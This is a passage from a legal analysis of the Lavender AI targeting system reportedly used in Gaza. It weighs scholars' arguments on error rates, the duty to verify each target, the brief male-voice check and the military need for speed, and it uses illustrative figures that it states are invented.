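The best argument for relying on statistics is that soldiers have always done so. A soldier who fires at a man in enemy uniform relies on the fact that nearly everyone in that uniform belongs to the enemy's forces, not on information about that particular man. Wolf calls the uniform a "proxy feature", because the man is a lawful target for his membership and not for his clothes. Chat groups and changes of phone are much weaker proxies, but Wolf accepts that many weak proxies together may be strong enough.

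He also considers measuring the error rate the first precaution an army should take. Without that measurement, a commander cannot know whether the method distinguishes fighters from civilians at all, or how many lives a further check would save. If the error rate is extremely high and human reviewers do not correct it, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the protocol prohibits. On this view, the law required the reported sample check.

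The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to each man individually. Suppose two armies each have a list that is 90 per cent correct. One has no other information about the people on its list, while the other has a file on each person that an analyst could read. If the second army leaves the files unread, it has not done everything feasible, even though its error rate is the same as the first army's. For the first army, the remaining question is whether a 90 per cent chance of being right is reasonable grounds for killing someone, and lawyers have not agreed on a figure.

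By the officers' accounts, the Israeli army held the raw intelligence behind the scores for at least some of the people on the list, but officers did not have to read it. In that case, a tested error rate could justify putting a man on a list for examination, but not skipping the examination.

Lawyers also disagree about the check for a male voice. Andersin writes that such a superficial check "cannot, under any circumstances" satisfy the principle of distinction between civilians and fighters. Wolf treats it as a real precaution, because it uses a feature that the system may not have used, and he would judge it by how many errors it catches. Wolf's approach is more useful for comparing checks, but it leads to much the same result here, because the check caught only one error in ten in the earlier invented sample.

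Wolf's reasoning implies that the legal case for checking each name is stronger when more of the list is wrong. Suppose a check catches half of the errors on a list of 1,000 names. It spares 100 civilians if 200 names are wrong, but only five if ten are wrong. When officers lowered the threshold on a day without targets, they should therefore have checked the added names more carefully than the others. None of Abraham's sources describes a stricter check for those names.

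### The argument from speed and scale

States must take only feasible precautions, which Schmitt defines as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. He adds that verification requires the use of reasonably available information, but not certainty. Wolf writes that an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage.

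Amy Neustein, who writes on forensic speaker recognition and is not a lawyer, makes the most forceful argument that Israel needed Lavender. In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026), she writes that Israel was fighting on several fronts, Hamas was holding more than 240 hostages, and Western allies were pressing for a quick end to the war. She argues that analysts could not have compared phone records and surveillance footage fast enough to produce tens of thousands of targets in weeks, and that without Lavender, Israel would have had to flatten whole areas with imprecise weapons.

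Her point about speed deserves weight, since no army at war can spend a month on each junior fighter. But flattening an area was not a lawful alternative. As Schmitt explains, an army that can identify and separately strike several military targets in a populated area may not bomb the area as if it were one target. If it cannot strike them separately, it must still respect the limits on civilian harm. The army could instead have attacked fewer junior militants at home, an option Neustein does not consider. The law allows an army to attack every member of an armed group but does not require it to, so the number of targets was partly the army's choice.

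The timing also weakens the argument. Schmitt notes that an army can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying a suspected civilian participant who is not in a firefight takes "far greater effort". The army reportedly approved a name before it began tracking the man, and the "Where's Daddy?" system raised an alert only when he came home. An officer might have had minutes to act on that alert, but could have read the file in the days before it.

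Schmitt argues that anyone who accuses Israel of taking too few precautions should name a feasible option it failed to take. He wrote this four months before the reports about Lavender, which make it easier to name one. The obvious option is to have an analyst read the file, and its benefits and drawbacks can at least be estimated, again with invented rates.

| On a list of 37,000 names with 90 per cent precision | Male-voice check | Analyst reads the file |
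|---|---|---|
| Time per name | 20 seconds | 1 hour |
| Wrongly flagged people still approved | 3,330 | 1,850 |
| Real operatives rejected | 0 | 1,665 |
| Time for 100 analysts working ten hours a day | About two hours | 37 days |

Reading the files keeps 1,480 more civilians from being approved as targets, and it also protects their families and neighbours, because nobody bombs the house of a man whom an analyst has rejected as a target. But it takes five weeks' work and results in 1,665 missed militants. A commander could argue that five weeks was too long in October 2023, when militants were still firing rockets at Israel. He would find it harder to argue that five minutes per name was too long, or that nobody could spare a few days to sample the list again after lowering the threshold.

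Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, likewise concludes that commanders need enough time to verify what such a system recommends and enough technical knowledge to understand it.

### The defence of the military's practice

Schmitt argues that Lavender helps an army obey the law because it gathers everything known about a person in one place, so an analyst is less likely to miss a report that clears him. He also thinks that failing to use such a system could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. He considers the criticism of the 20-second check "somewhat isolated" from the other steps in targeting.

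Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses Lavender, and his defence depends on the army's description of it. In his example, an analyst already suspects a man because of an intercepted call about a rocket attack, then searches Lavender for everything else on him. The officers described the reverse, in which Lavender supplied the name and nobody had to look for an intercepted call. Schmitt writes that reports of analysts accepting whatever the systems generate are "especially troubling". He disagrees with the critics mostly about what happened, and much less about what the law requires.

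The same is true of Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*. They call the reported 20 seconds and 10 per cent error rate alarming if accurate, but reply that lawyers and senior officers later check the facts and the legality of each target. They acknowledge that producing targets quickly and leaving little time to review them may not satisfy the duty to verify. They recommend that a separate authority approve each target and that legal advisers examine it, "without exceptions". If the army made an exception for junior militants in the autumn of 2023, as the officers' accounts suggest, it did not meet the standard set by its own defenders.

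### Judging a system instead of a strike

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a doctoral researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, go further than most critics in their study *Automating Civilian Harm* (June 2026), which examines Lavender under international humanitarian law. In an interview with them, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Netzpolitik reports their conclusion that using such software leads to systematic violations.

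In the interview, Woodcock says that everyone above the threshold "becomes a target for military strikes". If a score alone had that effect, the army would have breached the duty to verify on almost any reading of it, including Schmitt's. But the officers described at least a brief approval, and the military describes much more, so whether the army breached the duty depends more on whose account of that step is right than on the labels. Rehak describes the known positives as "actually confirmed cases of militants", which is more generous to the army than the description from the data science team source. The problem he and Woodcock describe would exist even with a perfect list of known militants, because a person can resemble a militant without being one.

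Schmitt would object to the word "systematic". He insists that lawyers assess harm to civilians attack by attack, and that outsiders rarely know what information a commander had. That is a good reason not to call a particular strike unlawful because of Lavender's error rate, but a weaker reason not to criticise the labels or the threshold. According to Wolf, the duty to verify also covers those choices, which the army made once for thousands of people. If a reviewer found that the training list included rescue workers and that officers approved names without reading any evidence, they could identify a failure without knowing the details of any one strike.

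Human Rights Watch used more cautious wording in 2024. It found that Lavender and three other digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and concluded that their use risked violating the rules on distinction and precautions. It drew on this work in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva that followed a UN General Assembly resolution.

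Schmitt notes that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their authority. Israel's responsibility as a state therefore doesn't depend on whether officers shortened the check on their own initiative or under orders, though that does matter for deciding which individuals to blame.

Mimran and Dahan want lawyers to intervene much earlier. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare before using them. They argue that Lavender should undergo such a review, although they acknowledge that it is disputed whether the article is customary international law. To catch a bad label, the reviewers would have to read the training list as well as the written definition of an operative, and to do so again whenever the unit retrained the system.
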